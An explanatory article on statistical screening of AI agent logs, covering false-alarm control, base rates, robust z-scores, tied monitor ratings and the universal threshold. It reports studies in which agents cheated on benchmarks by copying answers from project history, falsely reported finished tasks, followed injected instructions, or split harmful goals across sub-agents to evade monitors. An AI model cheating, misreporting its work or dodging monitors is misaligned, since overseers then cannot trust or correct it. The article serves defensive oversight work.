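# Statistical screening of AI agent logs: flagging anomalous records while limiting false alarms

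## What statistical screening of agent logs is

Statistical screening of agent logs is a method for choosing which records of an AI agent's activity a person should read. A program gives each record a higher score the more unusual or suspicious it looks, then flags the records whose scores pass a threshold. The method is statistical because its operators work out how often ordinary records would pass the threshold, and set it to keep these false alarms within a limit stated beforehand. The method predates AI agents. Factories monitor production lines this way, and computer-security researchers have applied it to audit logs since the 1980s.

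### Agents and their logs

An AI agent today is usually a language model running in a loop. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the UK AI Security Institute and several partner organisations, defines an agent as a system that pursues goals autonomously, uses tools such as a web browser or a code executor, makes a series of decisions, and determines for itself how to do the task. For example, an agent fixing a software bug opens files, runs the tests, reads the error messages, edits the code and runs the tests again, sometimes for hundreds of steps.

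An agent's log contains the instructions and user messages given to the model, the model's replies, reasoning and tool calls, and the results the tools returned. It also contains metadata: timestamps, error codes, and counts of tokens (the chunks of text a model processes, each roughly three quarters of an English word). The full log of one run is called a transcript. A screen scores and flags records, and a record can be a whole transcript, a single step, or a single action.

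Agent logs contain too much text for people to read in full. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran agents 21,730 times on nine benchmarks and collected 2.5 billion tokens of model calls, or about 115,000 tokens a run. The collection has since grown to 29,923 runs, according to *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026). At 250 words a minute, a person would need nearly six hours to read one average run and about 2,900 working years to read a million. Much of that text is probably repetition, since each call to a model usually resends the conversation so far. Even if nine tenths of the text were repeated, reading the rest would take about 290 working years. OpenAI monitored even more runs than that, tens of millions of internal coding runs in five months, according to the trade site IT Brief UK.

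Reading a random sample of logs works very well for finding common faults, but rare ones require a much larger sample. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) considers how many transcripts a reviewer must read without finding a fault before concluding with 95% confidence that the fault rate is below some limit. If the reviewer never misses a fault, the number is 59 for a limit of 5% and about 30,000 for a limit of 1 in 10,000. The paper calls it "functionally impossible" to rule out very low rates without an extremely large sample, and adds that such rates are probably acceptable when judging a benchmark. They are not acceptable to someone looking for the one run in 10,000 in which an agent wiped a customer's database, who needs a way to find that run without reading all the others.

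### From record to reviewer

One of the crudest scores is the number of tool calls in a transcript. Dubois and colleagues recommend summary statistics of this kind (message counts, token counts, conversation length) as a first way to find outliers. Better scores exist, but they take some care to build.

A score of 75 tool calls means nothing until one knows what ordinary transcripts score. The distribution of scores among ordinary records is the null distribution. Suppose that ordinary transcripts contain 40 tool calls on average, with a standard deviation of 10, and that the counts follow the bell-shaped Gaussian (or normal) curve. The z-score of a record is its distance from the average in standard deviations:

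z = (score − mean) / standard deviation

The transcript with 75 calls has a z-score of (75 − 40) / 10 = 3.5. The p-value is the probability that an ordinary record scores at least as high as the one observed. For z = 3.5 on a Gaussian curve, it is about 0.00023, or 233 in a million. Calculating the p-value from the z-score requires knowing the shape of the null distribution as well as its mean and spread. If extreme counts are more common among ordinary transcripts than the Gaussian curve implies, the true p-value is larger and the transcript is less unusual than it seemed.

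The operator then chooses a p-value threshold for flagging records. If the screen flags every record with a p-value of 0.001 or less, it will flag about one ordinary record in a thousand, by the definition of a p-value. The share of ordinary records that a screen flags is its false-positive rate. People then read the flagged records and decide what, if anything, went wrong.

The same chain works when the score comes from a language model instead of a count. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026), a monitoring model rates how suspicious an agent's conduct is on a scale from 1 to 10 as the run proceeds. An audit follows whenever the rating reaches a threshold, which the operator can adjust to the number of false alarms that human reviewers have time for.

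Many people first think of setting the threshold at three standard deviations, a rule that comes from industrial quality control. The statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards agency, gives the rule's false-positive rate for a normal distribution as 0.00135 in one direction and 0.0027 in both. That rate is low enough for a production line, where a one-sided rule applied to one measurement an hour raises a false alarm about once a month. The same rule applied to a million ordinary transcripts with normally distributed scores flags about 1,350 of them, all false alarms.

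### The base rate

Whether 1,350 false alarms are too many depends on how many real problems the logs contain. The base rate, which is the share of all records that are truly anomalous, may be very low in agent logs.

Suppose 100 of 1,000,000 transcripts are bad, and the detector catches 90 of them. Even with a false-positive rate of only 1%, it also raises about 10,000 false alarms. Fewer than 1% of the flagged transcripts are therefore bad.

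| False-positive rate | False alarms | True detections | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9,999 | 90 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 90 | 8.3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 90 | 47% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 90 | 90% |

The table flatters the detector somewhat, since in practice a stricter threshold also misses more of the bad transcripts. The general formula is Bayes' theorem. With base rate π, catch rate d and false-positive rate f:

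share of flags that are real = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

When π is tiny, the share of flags that are real depends mostly on how f compares with π. If the detector in the first row caught all 100 bad transcripts instead of 90, that share would rise from 0.9% to 1.0%. Cutting the false-positive rate by a factor of ten instead would raise it to 8.3%. The formula also shows why a small p-value is not the probability that a record is ordinary. Only 1% of ordinary transcripts are at least as unusual as one with a p-value of exactly 0.01, but that 1% amounts to about ten thousand transcripts.

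Stefan Axelsson (2000) described this problem in computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. He imagined a small office network that writes a million audit records a day and suffers two attempted intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records. The base rate is then 2 in 100,000. Even a detector that catches every intrusive record needs a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. If it catches only 70% of those records at the same false-positive rate, the share falls to 58%. Axelsson acknowledged that he had assumed both these frequencies and how many false alarms a person would tolerate. No one had tested that tolerance in intrusion detection, so he relied on studies of operators in power stations and paper mills, which seemed to indicate that most people lose faith in an alarm well before half of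 its alerts are false. This matters as much as the arithmetic, because reviewers who have learned to expect false alarms may dismiss a real one.

Test results can hide how many of a detector's flags would be false in live use. If half of the transcripts in a test set are bad, a detector with a 90% catch rate and a 1% false-positive rate is right in 99% of its flags. On the million transcripts above, the same detector is right in fewer than 1% of them. Pramod and colleagues point out that misuse is much rarer in the world than in a benchmark built to study it, so they avoid the F1 score, a common measure that shifts with the share of harmful cases. They instead report the share of harmful runs caught while the false-positive rate stays below 10%. This is a fair way to compare monitors, but in live use that limit would allow about 100,000 false alarms per million ordinary runs.

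### What an operator can ask for

Every useful threshold allows some false alarms, so operators have to decide which quantity to limit. The choice depends on how a false alarm would affect them.

The simplest quantity to limit is the expected number of false alarms, which is the number of ordinary records multiplied by the false-positive rate. A team that screens a million transcripts a night and can tolerate ten false alarms needs a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000. Correlation between transcripts does not affect this calculation, because expected values add even when records are not independent. But the result is only an average, and if false alarms cluster, some nights will produce fifty and many will produce none.

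Sometimes a single false alarm is one too many. Perhaps a flag automatically shuts an agent down for all its users, or strikes a company's entry from a public leaderboard. The quantity to limit is then the family-wise error rate: the probability of at least one false alarm in the whole screen. It is a far harsher demand. At a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, where nine flags in ten were right in the example above, the probability of at least one false alarm among 999,900 independent ordinary transcripts is

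1 − (1 − 0.00001)^999,900

which is more than 99.99%. To bring it down to 5% the operator would have to go to a false-positive rate of about 1 in 20 million, and would lose many of the 90 true detections on the way.

A research team collecting transcripts in which agents cheated doesn't need that, because it can accept some wrong entries as long as most are right. The share of flagged records that are false alarms in a single screen is the false discovery proportion, which counts as zero if the screen flags nothing. Its expected value is the false discovery rate, or FDR. In the last row of the table, the proportion is 10 out of 100, or 10%. A limit on the FDR lets the number of false alarms grow with the number of real finds. At 10%, a screen with 1,000 true detections may have about 111 false ones. When there is nothing to find, every flag is false and the proportion is one if the screen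 flags anything, so the FDR equals the family-wise error rate. Like the expected number of false alarms, the FDR is an average over many imagined screens, and any one screen can have a higher proportion of false alarms.

A small team may have a fixed review budget. If its members can read 200 transcripts a day, they read the 200 with the highest scores. This requires only a ranking, not a null distribution, and their workload is predictable. But it gives them no guarantee about error rates. On a day with no bad transcripts they read 200 ordinary ones, and on a day with 1,000 bad ones they miss at least 800, with no sign that the day was different. A budget can also apply only to false alarms. Pramod and colleagues fix the share of benign runs that a monitor may flag, then look for the monitor that catches the most harmful runs. This kind of budget limits the false-positive rate, so someone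 has to estimate how ordinary runs score.

### Unusual records and harmful ones

All of these limits concern how often ordinary records cross a threshold, not whether a record is harmful. Axelsson described anomaly detection as treating everything unusual as suspect and worth a closer look, and contrasted it with signature detection, which searches for patterns that somebody has already judged undesirable. Anomaly detection can find things nobody thought to list, but it can also flag unusual records that are harmless and miss harmful ones that look ordinary.

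Many odd records are harmless. Dubois and colleagues found agent logs containing missing software packages, connection timeouts, denied permissions and badly configured test environments, all of which are faults in the agent's surroundings rather than in the agent. A network outage could leave hundreds of transcripts of unusual length. Flagging them would help whoever maintains the system but waste the time of someone investigating misconduct. The statistical guarantee doesn't prevent this, because it covers only records that follow the null distribution, and transcripts from the outage don't. A screen can therefore meet a 10% limit on its FDR even when half of the records it flags are harmless.

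Harmful records can be too common to stand out. Kapoor and colleagues found that on two benchmarks agents had violated an explicit instruction in their final answer in over 60% of failed tasks. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) concerns false success, where an agent reports that it has completed a task but the state of the system shows that it has not. In some domains of tau2-bench, a test of customer-service agents, the rate was 44–52%, compared with 3% in settings where an independent process could verify the agent's actions. A threshold in the tail of the distribution will not catch a fault that occurs in half of all runs, but the random sample of 59 transcripts would have revealed it within the first few.

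What a screen can catch depends on how it scores each record. On one benchmark, Kapoor and colleagues found eight cases in which agents had found the answers online. Such a run may be unusually short, and Dubois and colleagues suggest looking at successful runs with suspiciously few steps. A screen that flags only high counts of tool calls would miss a short run. The same logs also contained agents that booked flights with the wrong credit card. Such a booking can use the same tools in the same order as a correct one, so a program that only counts calls can give it an average score. Kapoor and colleagues found these cases by having a language model read the transcripts for specific kinds of misconduct.

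## Turning log records into comparable scores

An operator has to decide what counts as one record, such as a single action or a whole transcript, before choosing how to score it. Averaging over a long transcript can hide a fault in one action, but scoring each action separately may miss a fault that is spread over fifty of them.

### Choosing the unit

The smallest unit usually scored is a single action, such as a tool call. Scoring each action separately shows a reviewer where to look and lets a program stop a suspicious action before it runs, but it misses faults in the order or repetition of actions. *TrajAD* (2026), which trains a small language model to check agent runs, gives the example of an agent stuck in a loop. Each call is plausible by itself, so a reviewer can only tell from the sequence that the agent is making no progress.

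*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) makes the same argument about harmful conduct. It describes an internal model that works alone for very long periods. Many safety controls check one action at a time, blocking what the rules disallow and asking the user about anything sensitive. But over hours or days, every step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to an outcome that nobody would have approved. OpenAI paused the model after several incidents and added a monitor that reads the whole run so far and can halt it until the user has looked. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the missed ones to be of low severity. OpenAI gives no counts or false-positive rate, so the replay is weak evidence for how well such a monitor works.

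Pramod and colleagues, at the University of Oxford, measured how much it helps a monitor to read the conversation so far instead of only the current message. Their benchmark has about 6,200 transcripts, mostly written by a language model, and covers two kinds of misuse. In a decomposition attack, the user splits a harmful goal into requests that look harmless one by one. In a prompt injection, an email or other tool result contains a malicious instruction that the agent may follow. They compared monitors by AUC, the probability that a random harmful transcript scores higher than a random harmless one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). On decomposition attacks, reading the conversation so far raised the AUC by 0.03 to 0.09 on all nine models that ran both monitors. With Google's Gemma 4, it rose from 0.91 to 0.96. The single-message monitor did surprisingly well, possibly because in many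 of these transcripts the agent took a plainly harmful step long before the end.

A reviewer given one score for a whole transcript may not know where to look. One of the best monitors in the Oxford benchmark had an AUC of 0.95 on decomposition attacks, but its first flag fell between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the goal in only 43% of the harmful transcripts. Most of the other first flags came too early.

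A common compromise is to score every step in context and give the transcript the highest of its step scores. Long transcripts then have more chances to raise a false alarm. If one ordinary step in 10,000 passes the threshold, up to 0.1% of ordinary 10-step transcripts will be flagged, but up to 5% of ordinary 500-step transcripts. To limit false alarms per transcript, an operator has to set the threshold using transcript scores.

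Some faults are visible only across several runs. Pramod and colleagues describe an agent that gives each piece of a harmful task to a different sub-agent, so that no sub-agent's transcript reveals the goal. They suggest watching the transcript of the agent that gives the orders, since it contains every request. Scoring groups of runs can also reveal a model's habit that looks normal in any single transcript, but one bad run will barely change its group's score.

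### Kinds of score

Counts and durations are the easiest scores to compute, and they need little access to the agent. *TraceAegis* (2025), a detector of abnormal agent runs, is designed to use only the inputs and outputs of each tool and the order of the calls. A network gateway can record all of these even when the agent's prompts and reasoning are confidential. Combining several simple features can work well if there are labelled examples of the fault. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) describes a detector that learned from 16 features of each run and caught up to 98% of silent failures. A detector trained this way may miss faults that were not in its examples.

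The order of tool calls can also provide a score. Suppose that in 1,000 ordinary cases an agent that had just read a file went on to edit one 700 times, run the tests 299 times and upload something once. A standard measure of rarity is −log₂(p), where p is the share of cases in which that call came next, so the edit scores 0.5, the tests 1.7 and the upload 10. Programs usually add a small amount to every count, because a call that had never followed the previous one would otherwise score infinity. Adding these scores over a run tends to give long runs higher totals, while averaging them can obscure rare events: one step scoring 10 among 99 steps scoring 1 raises the average only to 1.09. A loop of reading and editing gets a low average because every pair of calls in it is common. A long loop can have a high total, but so can any other long run.

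A program can also score a record by the meaning of its text, which counts and call orders don't measure. A model converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The score is the distance between the record's embedding and those of ordinary records.

Scores can fail to separate faulty records from good ones if the records are summarized poorly. In *Trajectory Guard*, Advani (2026) used GPT-5 to insert one to three wrong steps into good agent plans, averaged the embeddings of each plan's steps, and ran standard outlier detectors on the averages. For two of the detectors, 43% and 45% of the flagged plans were faulty, which is no better than flagging at random, since about 46% of all the test plans were faulty. For a third detector, 86% of the flagged plans were faulty, but it found only 57% of the faulty plans. Advani thinks averaging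 dilutes the wrong steps. A model that read the steps in order and also compared the plan with the task found 91% of the faulty plans, and 94% of the plans it flagged were faulty. These figures come from a single researcher and mostly artificial faults. The two outside test sets contained no ordinary plans, so they can't be used to measure false alarms.

A language model can instead read the record and rate how suspicious it is, but its accuracy depends heavily on how the prompt is worded. In the Oxford benchmark, every prompt-injection transcript contains a malicious instruction, but in the harmless ones the agent ignores it. Gemma 4's AUC was 0.52, barely better than guessing, when it was asked how malicious the tasks in the conversation were overall, and 0.985 when it was asked about the agent's latest action.

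Even a good prompt may not help with a kind of misconduct that nobody has thought of. In *Hodoscope*, Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026) showed Claude Opus 4.6 a command that a coding agent had used to look up the correct answer in a project's history. The model called it "a routine investigation step" and recognised the problem only after they described the trick. Though only one example, this was part of their reason for building a tool that needs no description of the misconduct in advance.

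### Comparing groups of agents

The tool, also called Hodoscope, looks for actions that one group of runs contains much more often than others do. The groups may be different models on the same benchmark, or one model under different conditions. It works as follows:

1. A language model summarises each tool call in two short lines, stating what the agent did and why, and leaving out the names of projects, files and functions. Without this step, actions tend to cluster by the project the agent was working on.
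2. An embedding model turns each summary into a list of 3,072 numbers.
3. A method called t-SNE places the actions on a flat map, with similar ones close together. The program temporarily adds copies of points from small groups so that large groups do not dominate the layout.
4. The program estimates how densely each group occupies every part of the map, then subtracts the average density of the other groups:

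   difference for group g = density of g − average density of the other groups

5. A person reads actions from the areas where the difference is large. The program can suggest an order that favours those areas while keeping each new action far from those already read, so that the reviewer doesn't see twenty near-copies in a row.

Zhong and colleagues tested it on three sets of coding runs. In Commit0, agents rewrite code that the benchmark's makers removed from a software project. ImpossibleBench contains tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating. In the SWE-bench set, they compared iQuest-Coder with four other models at fixing real software bugs. They used a strict rule to identify the clearest cases of cheating and counted how many actions a reviewer would read before reaching one.

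| Test | Actions in the group under review | Share that were clear cheating | Actions read, Hodoscope | Actions read, random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | 940 | 17.3% | 1 | 6 |
| ImpossibleBench | 26,375 | 1.1% | 4 | 91 |
| SWE-bench | 4,006 | 3.3% | 3 | 29 |

The Commit0 cheating was a new discovery. Agents had been copying the original code, which was still in the project's history. After the maintainers removed the history, the score of the worst-affected model, MiniMax-M2.5, fell from 50.0% to 18.8%. ImpossibleBench is the more impressive result, because one in six Commit0 actions was cheating and someone reading them in random order would also have found it quickly. Only on ImpossibleBench did the comparison between groups make a large difference. Without it, the reviewer would have read 62 actions on that test, but still only 1 and 4 on the other two. On SWE-bench the summaries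 mattered most. When the program embedded the raw text instead, the first hit came at action 31, no earlier than in random order.

A reviewer who didn't know which group contained the cheating would have had to look through several, but the counts start inside that group. Hodoscope also needs a suitable comparison group. If all the groups cheat equally often, the difference disappears, and misconduct in a single run may be too rare to form a visible cluster. Zhong and colleagues use the difference as a visual guide, without a p-value, so an operator cannot tell from it how many areas of large difference would appear among groups that behave alike. Summarising and embedding 11,855 actions cost only about $35; at that rate, a million would cost roughly $3,000.

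### Standardising within groups

Suppose that 99% of an agent's runs fix software bugs and 1% move databases to a new system. Bug fixes take 40 tool calls on average, with a standard deviation of 10, and database moves take 120, with a standard deviation of 20. If the operator pools all the runs, the mean is 40.8 and the standard deviation 12.9. The z-scores then look like this:

| Run | Tool calls | z-score in the pool | z-score within its task type |
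|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary database move | 120 | 6.1 | 0.0 |
| Database move that stopped early | 40 | −0.1 | −4.0 |
| Unusually long bug fix | 79 | 3.0 | 3.9 |

The ordinary database move looks extreme because the pooled mean and standard deviation are computed almost entirely from bug fixes. With Gaussian counts and a threshold of three standard deviations, a screen of a million pooled runs would flag about 9,800 of the 10,000 database moves and about 40 bug fixes. The move that stopped early may be the one worth reading, but it would look average. The remedy is to subtract the mean of the record's own task type and divide by that type's standard deviation.

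Model versions need the same treatment. If a new version checks its work more often and makes twice as many calls, pooling its runs with the old version's will put most of its ordinary runs near the top of the ranking. Length can skew text scores in a similar way. Advani's model became less precise on plans of more than ten steps because it gave long but valid plans higher scores. Grouping the plans by length might have prevented some of those false alarms.

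Even on a fixed scale, the same rating, such as 7 out of 10, can mean different things for different kinds of transcripts. Pramod and colleagues found that one Gemma 4 monitor needed a threshold of 8.2 on the decomposition transcripts but only 1.2 on the prompt-injection ones to keep false alarms on harmless transcripts within 10%. A single threshold of 5 would have exceeded that limit on the decomposition transcripts and been needlessly high for the prompt-injection ones.

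Small groups give poor estimates. The estimated standard deviation is typically off by about 25% with ten Gaussian records and by about 5% with 200 (more if many of the 200 are repeated runs of one task). An operator with only a few database moves may do better to group them with other long tasks than to rely on a standard deviation estimated from those few alone.

Standardising within a group also hides behaviour the whole group shares. MiniMax-M2.5 finished its Commit0 runs in 376 seconds while it could copy the old code, and in 1,404 seconds once it couldn't. Compared only with one another, the fast runs would have seemed normal. An operator can standardise within groups to find odd runs, and separately compare the groups with each other, as Hodoscope does, to find shared behaviour.

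### Outliers that hide themselves

The mean and standard deviation usually come from the same logs that the operator wants to screen, so the outliers affect the standard by which they are judged. Take eleven runs of one task with these numbers of tool calls:

34, 36, 38, 39, 40, 41, 42, 44, 46, 150, 160

The last two runs are obviously unusual. But the mean of all eleven is 60.9 and the standard deviation is 46.7, so the z-score of the run with 160 calls is only (160 − 60.9) / 46.7 = 2.1, and that of the run with 150 calls is 1.9, both below three. Each long run raises the mean and standard deviation, which lowers the other's z-score as well as its own. The other nine runs have a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 3.8, which would put the two long runs about 29 and 32 standard deviations above the mean.

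In a very small group, a single outlier can inflate the standard deviation enough to escape detection. The largest possible z-score among n records is (n − 1)/√n. For ten records this is 2.85, so even a run with a million calls could not pass a threshold of three.

The usual remedy is to replace the mean with the median and the standard deviation with the median absolute deviation, or MAD. To find the MAD, take the distance of each record from the median, then take the median of those distances. The robust z-score is

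(x − median) / (1.4826 × MAD)

Multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 gives an estimate of the standard deviation when the data are Gaussian. Half of all values in a Gaussian distribution lie within 0.6745 standard deviations of the median, so the MAD equals 0.6745 standard deviations, and 1/0.6745 is 1.4826.

The eleven runs have a median of 41 calls. Their distances from it are 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 3, 5, 5, 7, 109 and 119, and the median of these distances, the MAD, is 3. The run with 160 calls has a robust z-score of 119 / (1.4826 × 3) = 26.8, and the run with 150 calls has 24.5. The ordinary runs all score between −1.6 and 1.2. Changing the 160 to 16,000 would not change the median or the MAD.

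Masking can also happen in large logs, and the records that cause it may be harmless. Suppose a network fault makes 5% of bug-fixing runs repeat their requests until they reach 1,000 calls. The mean rises to 88 and the standard deviation to about 209. A run with 120 calls, which would normally have a z-score of 8, now has one of 0.15, but its robust z-score is still about 7.5.

Robust scores also have drawbacks. With Gaussian data, the MAD needs about 2.7 times as many records as the standard deviation to reach the same precision, which makes small groups even more of a problem. The MAD is also zero when more than half of the records share one value, so the formula divides by zero. This can happen with counts of denied permissions if most runs have none. The robust z-score measures distance from the bulk of the records more reliably, but the probability of a given distance still depends on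 the shape of the tail. Ranking a record against logged ordinary records avoids assuming a shape, but it cannot separate records that have the same score.

### Tied ratings

Ties matter most at the top of the scale, where a screen sets its threshold. Suppose a language model rates transcripts from 1 to 10 and gives a 10 to a share φ of the benign ones. A threshold of 10 flags all of that share, and a lower threshold flags at least as many, so the false-positive rate can't fall below φ unless the screen flags nothing. Standardising the ratings doesn't help, because equal ratings within a group become equal z-scores.

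Pramod and colleagues found that this floor can be very high. When Gemma 4 rated the overall malice of the tasks in the prompt-injection transcripts, 63% of the benign ones got a 10, even though each rating was the average of five attempts. Nine other prompts judged the conversation instead of the agent's action. On the same test, eight of them had floors between 11% and 100%, and the ninth could meet the 10% limit but caught only 22% of the harmful transcripts. On decomposition attacks, four of the nine each gave the top rating to between 10% and 31% of benign transcripts.

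Stricter limits are even harder to meet. Pramod and colleagues tried three main monitors on both kinds of attack with Gemma 4. In five of the six cases, no threshold kept the false-positive rate within 2%. A screen of a million transcripts may need a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, which is impossible if one benign transcript in a thousand gets the top rating.

A coarse scale can also cause error rates to change sharply from one threshold to the next. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave each message a whole-number rating. On decomposition attacks, flagging transcripts rated 9 or higher produced a false-positive rate of about 14%, over the 10% limit. Flagging only those rated 10 produced no false alarms among roughly 130 benign transcripts, but caught 55% of the harmful ones. Haiku's AUC was about 0.95, similar to those of models that caught over 90% within the same limit. Zero false alarms in a sample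 this small is also compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 2%.

Averaging five ratings allows steps of 0.2 instead of 1, although transcripts that get a 10 every time remain tied. Another option is to use the probability that the model assigns to its verdict. Pramod and colleagues did this with Llama Guard 4, a model trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. On decomposition attacks, it put few benign transcripts at the top of the scale and caught 83% of the harmful ones within the 10% limit. On prompt injections it caught only 49%, since finer scores do not help when the model was trained to detect something else.

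Software faults can also cause ties. One of the Oxford monitors used up its output allowance on reasoning before it reached a rating, and the program recorded the missing ratings as 1. The monitor's AUC was 0.50, compared with 0.97 after the researchers turned the reasoning off. The fault also reduced the number of distinct scores from 303 to 10, and an operator can check that number without knowing which transcripts are harmful.

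## The universal threshold

An operator who has comparable scores, with few ties, still needs a number at which to start flagging. One well-known formula requires only the number of records and the spread of ordinary scores. If n ordinary records have independent Gaussian scores with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, there is only a small chance that any of them will exceed

σ√(2 log n)

where log is the natural logarithm. Statisticians call this the universal threshold. Standardised scores have σ = 1, so a screen of a million records would flag z-scores above 5.26.

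### A rule for cleaning signals

David Donoho and Iain Johnstone proposed the threshold in "Ideal spatial adaptation by wavelet shrinkage" (1994), a paper about removing noise from measured signals. A wavelet transform turns n noisy measurements into n coefficients, each of which describes how much the signal varies at one place and on one scale. If the true signal is smooth apart from a few jumps, most of it ends up in a few large coefficients, while the noise spreads evenly over all of them. The method then takes three steps:

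1. Compute the wavelet coefficients of the noisy measurements.
2. Set every coefficient smaller than σ√(2 log n) in absolute value to zero, and move the others towards zero by the same amount.
3. Reverse the transform to get a cleaned signal.

Noise alone rarely produces a coefficient above the threshold, so the cleaned signal has almost no false wiggles. Donoho and Johnstone estimated σ from the median absolute deviation of the finest-scale coefficients.

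As in this problem, the operator of a log screen has a long list of numbers, nearly all noise, and doesn't know which ones are exceptions. A threshold that noise rarely crosses will rarely flag an ordinary record, whatever the numbers measure.

The wavelet transform that Donoho and Johnstone used turns independent Gaussian measurement noise into independent Gaussian noise in the coefficients, so the formula's assumptions hold whenever the instrument's noise has that form. There is no comparable reason to trust those assumptions for tool-call counts or a language model's suspicion ratings.

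Donoho and Johnstone also had a different aim, which was to keep the squared error of the cleaned signal small. They proved that their method's expected squared error is at most 2 log n + 1 times the sum of σ² and the error of an ideal method that knows which coefficients stand out from the noise. For a million coefficients, that factor is 28.6. The universal threshold is rather high even for minimizing squared error. In the same paper, they derived a threshold with a better worst-case guarantee, and for 1,024 coefficients it is about 2.2σ instead of 3.7σ. The higher threshold gives a cleaner-looking result, and wrongly deleting a small coefficient does little harm to a picture. In log screening, a threshold set too high might miss a transcript in which an agent wiped a database.

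The universal threshold also works well only when real signals are rare. Johnstone and Silverman (2004) simulated 10,000 noisy values, of which between 5 and all 10,000 contained a signal, and measured the estimation error for thresholds from 0 to the universal threshold of 4.29. Keeping every value as measured gives an average squared error of 1, in units of σ². If all 10,000 values contain a signal of size 2, setting everything below 4.29 to zero deletes about 99% of them and raises the average squared error to about 4, so using no threshold would be better.

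### Deriving the threshold

Take standardised scores, and let Z be the score of an ordinary record. The chance that Z exceeds a threshold t is the area under the bell curve to the right of t, and the height of the curve at x is

φ(x) = e^(−x²/2) / √(2π)

This area has no simple formula, but it has a simple upper bound. To the right of t, the ratio x/t is greater than 1, so multiplying the height of the curve by x/t can only increase the area. The larger area is exactly φ(t)/t, which gives

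P(Z > t) ≤ e^(−t²/2) / (t√(2π))

Now let t = √(2 log n). Then t²/2 = log n, and e^(−log n) = 1/n, so

P(Z > t) ≤ 1 / (n√(4π log n))

The expected number of false alarms among n ordinary records is n times this probability:

expected false alarms ≤ 1 / √(4π log n)

For a million records, the bound on the expected number of false alarms is 0.076, and the exact value is 0.073. Correlation between records does not change the expected number.

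The 2 under the square root is the smallest number that works for every n. With √(1.6 log n) instead, the expected number of false alarms would be about 1.3 for a million records and 2.8 for a hundred million, and it would keep growing. With 2 it falls, though very slowly:

| Records (n) | Threshold | Expected false alarms, high scores only | Expected false alarms, both directions | Median of the largest ordinary score |
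|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4.29 | 0.089 | 0.177 | 3.81 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.26 | 0.073 | 0.147 | 4.83 |
| 100,000,000 | 6.07 | 0.064 | 0.128 | 5.68 |

Wavelet coefficients can be large and positive or large and negative, so the original method used both tails. An operator who wants to find suspiciously short runs as well as long ones should also use both tails, which doubles the expected number of false alarms at a given threshold. Replacing n with 2n in the formula almost exactly cancels the increase. For a million records, this raises the threshold from 5.26 to 5.39, and the expected number of false alarms across both tails is 0.072.

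### How large the largest ordinary score is

The universal threshold is a little higher than the largest value to expect from n Gaussian scores, although people often describe it as that value. For a million ordinary records, the threshold is 5.26. The top score is below 4.83 in half of all screens of that size and above the threshold in only about 7%. The ratio of the typical maximum to the threshold approaches 1 as n grows, but it is only 0.93 at a hundred million records.

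Extreme-value theory describes how the maximum varies from one screen to the next. For large n, its distribution approaches the Gumbel law, a curve with a longer tail on the right than on the left:

P(√(2 log n) × (maximum − b) ≤ x) → exp(−e^(−x))

b = √(2 log n) − (log log n + log 4π) / (2√(2 log n))

For a million records, b is 4.77 and the maximum usually lies within a few tenths of it. An operator could use the Gumbel law to choose a threshold with a stated chance of any false alarm, but the law is an approximation, and its error shrinks only about as fast as 1/log n. Going from a million records to a trillion only halves the error. For a 0.1% chance of any false alarm among a million records, the law gives a threshold of 6.08 instead of the correct 6.00, and the real chance at 6.08 is about 0.06%.

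That mistake is conservative and easy to avoid. If the scores are independent and Gaussian, the probability that none of n ordinary records exceeds t is exactly (1 − p)^n, where p is the tail area beyond t, and any statistics program can compute it. The limiting law is more useful for understanding why the maximum grows so slowly than for setting a threshold.

### An error level that depends on n

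The formula for the universal threshold does not include an error rate, so the operator cannot choose one. Among independent ordinary records, the chance of at least one false alarm is 7.1% with a million records and 8.5% with ten thousand. With a Bonferroni threshold, the operator chooses the error rate first and calculates the threshold from it.

The error rate falls too slowly as n grows for a larger log to be a practical solution. The expected number of false alarms reaches 0.05 at about 25 trillion records and 0.01 at about 10^345 records.

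The choice of batch matters much more. Suppose an agent service produces a million ordinary transcripts a day. If the operator screens them together every night, the threshold is 5.26 and the expected number of false alarms is 0.073 a day. If the operator screens them every hour instead, each batch contains about 41,700 transcripts and the threshold is 4.61. The expected number of false alarms per batch is similar, at 0.083, but the 24 batches add up to 2.0 a day, 27 times as many as the nightly screen on the same transcripts. A transcript with a score of 5 would be flagged in the hourly screen but not in the nightly one.

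The unit of scoring has a similar effect. If each of those million transcripts contains 100 actions and the operator scores every action, n is a hundred million and the threshold is 6.07. In wavelet work, there is usually a natural choice of n, the number of measurements in the signal. In a log screen, n is partly an administrative decision, so an operator who uses the formula should work out how many false alarms per day or month it implies.

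### The price in missed anomalies

Suppose that a fault adds a fixed amount to a record's score, measured in standard deviations of ordinary scores, and leaves the spread unchanged. The chance of catching such a record is the area under the bell curve above (threshold − shift). These are the results at the universal threshold:

| Shift | 10,000 records | 1,000,000 records | 100,000,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|
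| 3 | 10% | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 39% | 10% | 1.9% |
| 5 | 76% | 40% | 14% |
| 6 | 96% | 77% | 47% |
| 7 | 99.7% | 96% | 82% |

In the earlier example, ordinary transcripts averaged 40 tool calls, with a standard deviation of 10. For a screen of a million transcripts, the universal threshold is about 93 calls. A fault that adds 70 calls will almost always push a run over it. If a fault adds 40 calls, nine out of ten affected runs fall below the threshold, even though the fault doubles the length of an average run.

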